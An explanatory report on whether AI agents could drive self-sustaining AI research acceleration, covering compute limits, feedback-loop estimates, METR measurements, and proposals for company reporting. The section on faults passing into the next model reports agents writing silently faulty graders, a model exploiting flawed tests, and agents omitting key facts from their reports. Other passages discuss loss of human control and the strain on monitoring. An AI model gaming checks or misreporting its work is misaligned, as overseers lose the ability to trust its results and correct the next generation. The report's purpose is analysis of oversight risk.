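Delegation is often more favourable in practice than in this calculation, because a failed attempt may leave useful code behind and the person can do something else while the agent works. But writing clear instructions also takes time, and the calculation assumes that the check catches every failure.

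### Limits from computing power

Agents that did all the staff's work would still need processors to run their experiments. If they proposed ten times as many experiments but the company had no more processors than before, research would speed up only to the extent that the agents chose better experiments or reduced the computing each one needed.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much extra labour would help. Economists expect an input's share of costs to match its effect on output in a company that spends efficiently. If labour is a third of costs, 1% more labour gives about 0.33% more output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If that share stayed fixed, eight times as much labour would only double research effort, since 8^(1/3) is 2. But the share could change, and an attempt to measure how well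 labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

Agents also need processors to run. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Some improvements help only in large training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the largest scale. If the best methods need ever larger runs, automated researchers with a fixed number of processors will eventually run out of useful improvements. Adding processors takes money, electricity and permission to build data centres, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

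The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic removed evidence from the public report, including the analysis of several bottlenecks.

### Diminishing returns

Research also tends to get harder as people find the easier improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a GPU kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, so it can become at most twice as fast. Agents may make rapid progress on problems like this, where results are quick to check, and then slow down as the remaining gains shrink. In that case, the early progress would be noticeable but wouldn't sustain itself.

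Ball describes a similar pattern in computing power. Ten times as much compute might raise a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase from 99% to 99.9%. For long tasks, the return may not diminish sharply, even though the second gain is much smaller. On a task with 100 steps that must all succeed, a model with 99% reliability per step finishes 37% of the time, while one with 99.9% finishes 90% of the time. How quickly returns diminish therefore depends on what the model is used for.

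There may also be many easy improvements left. Ball cites a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a single company's researchers make training about four times as efficient every year. If agents can keep finding such gains after people would have run out of them, returns will diminish more slowly than they have in the past.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine all this in one condition. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and processors stayed fixed. In their model, it can if

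return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

where the points are those of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 7 points. The condition therefore holds if one extra point of capability adds more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

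To estimate the real figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point.

After one trip round the loop, algorithms are three times as efficient and further improvements are harder to find. In this model, research effort also has to triple to keep up the pace. At 9% per point, the 7-point gain in capability multiplies research effort by only about 1.9, so more people and processors have to supply the rest.

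The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. A loop below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If every improvement leads to another that is 0.56 times as large, the total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … ≈ 2.3

times the original. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that is too weak to sustain itself.

The 0.56 is a rough guess. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A worker's productivity also usually rises more than total research effort does, because research depends on compute too. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the extra revenue from better models, which pays for more processors.

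Naam's estimate is much lower. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop that weak would mean AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points. That is close to the 1.6-fold rise in experiments at OpenAI and far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers report. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on how much one trusts researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

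### Other estimates of the speedup

In July 2026, METR measured how well agents improve training code without help. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. METR first estimated that a 1% speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then started agents from a record set in March and let them spend up to $10,000 on models and processors.

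The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. It was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, whose changes made the program 1% to 1.5% faster. The figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour, but they suggest that agents working alone added little to what people had achieved on this problem at a cost of very roughly $250,000.

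Anthropic's own estimates of its overall speedup rose during the year. When its staff reported the fourfold gain in April, Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large, according to Naam. By September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Mowshowitz reports. Its estimate in the card for Haiku, a smaller model, was about 1.7 times, and including newer unreleased models brings the figure to METR's 1.9.

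Critics of METR's report say that much of this growth may come from spending on computing power, which has grown even faster, as Ball describes in *Iron Makes Iron*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company can also use new processors to run experiments and agents.

### A moving target

A loop that is too weak today may get stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% per point is an average over 16 points of progress, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the return on those nine would already be at the threshold. We can't tell from the published data how the gain was spread across the 16 points.

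The change could also be hard to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements carry over from one generation of AI to the next and finds that they can start to compound before progress visibly speeds up. Fast progress can also come from other sources without compounding. Anthropic told investors in November that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might fail again, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, an article on the Romanian site Ziare.com.

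Forecasts have a mixed record too. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people who have done well in forecasting contests) how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines processors and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answers were 20% and 8%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. By contrast, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026) in a September interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not very strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was close. The interview came six weeks before METR's report.

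Even in a strong feedback loop, each generation of models takes time to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can rise without limit in a finite time only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be no more than 12 generations a year, however good the agents were. Progress could still be faster than exponential under such a limit, and could be too fast for governments and companies to react.

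The moving-target reply is therefore a good reason not to be reassured about 2027 or 2028 by a loop strength of 0.56. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is near, because diminishing returns and compute shortages may also worsen.

### Faults that pass into the next model

When an agent helps to build a language model, its mistakes can become part of that model. Suppose the following happens:

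1. An agent writes the program that marks answers during reinforcement learning, and the program accepts some wrong answers.
2. The new model earns rewards for those answers and learns to produce more of them.
3. The agent reports the score from the same faulty program, so the model looks better than it is.
4. The company uses the new model to write and review code for the next one.

This example is hypothetical, but versions of its first three steps occurred in the earlier tests. Agents wrote code with silent faults, a model with more reinforcement learning exploited flawed tests more often, and the agents in InnovationEval left important facts out of their reports. Whether a fault would survive several generations depends on how carefully people check the work between generations.

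A check that misses only a few failures may not be enough. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 46, and the check catches nine out of ten failures without rejecting any good work. About 5 of the 54 failures get through, so roughly one in ten accepted results is wrong. If the agents instead succeed at 80% of 1,000 tasks, only about 2% of accepted results are wrong, but the number of undetected failures rises from about 5 to 20.

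The time needed for checking also grows, from 100 hours to 1,000 at an hour per task. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that its agents did three days of work for every day its researchers did. If every four hours of that work needed an hour of checking, checking would take up three quarters of each researcher's day. Time for checking could then become the scarcest resource in AI research, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to check less.

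Companies can use other models to check models, but the checkers may miss the same mistakes as the models they check. Reruns with fresh seeds and tests on hidden data avoid this problem, but they can't show whether a model is hiding something or has learned a habit that the tests don't cover.

Anthropic acknowledges that if AI systems can fully build their successors, people may be more likely to lose control of them, and that securing and monitoring the systems will matter much more. The company also told investors that it doesn't expect Claude to be able to safely develop new frontier models on its own without substantial human oversight. Ball, who thinks many fears about self-improvement are exaggerated, agrees that people should keep practical control and supports laws to enforce this.

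METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in November that none of its current models met its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", though that might change imminently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already reached that point. The threshold is much less useful as a warning if informed people can't agree on whether Anthropic has crossed it.

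### Could agents speed up safety research too?

The agents that improve training code can also work on making AI systems safer. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, OpenAI says it wants to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem (how to make AI systems behave as people intend), and find ways for people to remain part of the process. If safety research speeds up at least as much as other AI research, faster progress need not leave safety further behind.

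There is a little evidence that agents can help with safety research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers reportedly beat people in a limited comparison, although a program scored their work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to verify, and some of the most important safety questions have answers that are hard to verify. It is much easier to measure whether a model trains faster than whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Agents may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than on safety unless researchers find good ways to measure safety.

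A slower pace would also give safety researchers more time. Kahn writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown as the company reported its progress towards self-improvement. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such a delay helps only if people use the time to improve safeguards.

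### What companies could report

Outsiders know little about how strong the loop is because the companies hold most of the data. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for common measurements, incident-reporting protocols, and national and international standards for the most advanced AI. These measures would improve substantially on voluntary reports if all the leading companies had to use the same definitions and let someone check the figures.

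By 1 December, OpenAI had gone further and proposed limits on capability. InfoCom reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set limit, and that the criteria for the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

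OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published values with private code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Perplexity is also a late indicator of self-improvement, because it measures a model only after the company has trained it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures that could change earlier, including how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The division of spending may be the easiest to audit because it doesn't require anyone to decide who had an idea. No public data exist on how much research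 spending goes to running agents.
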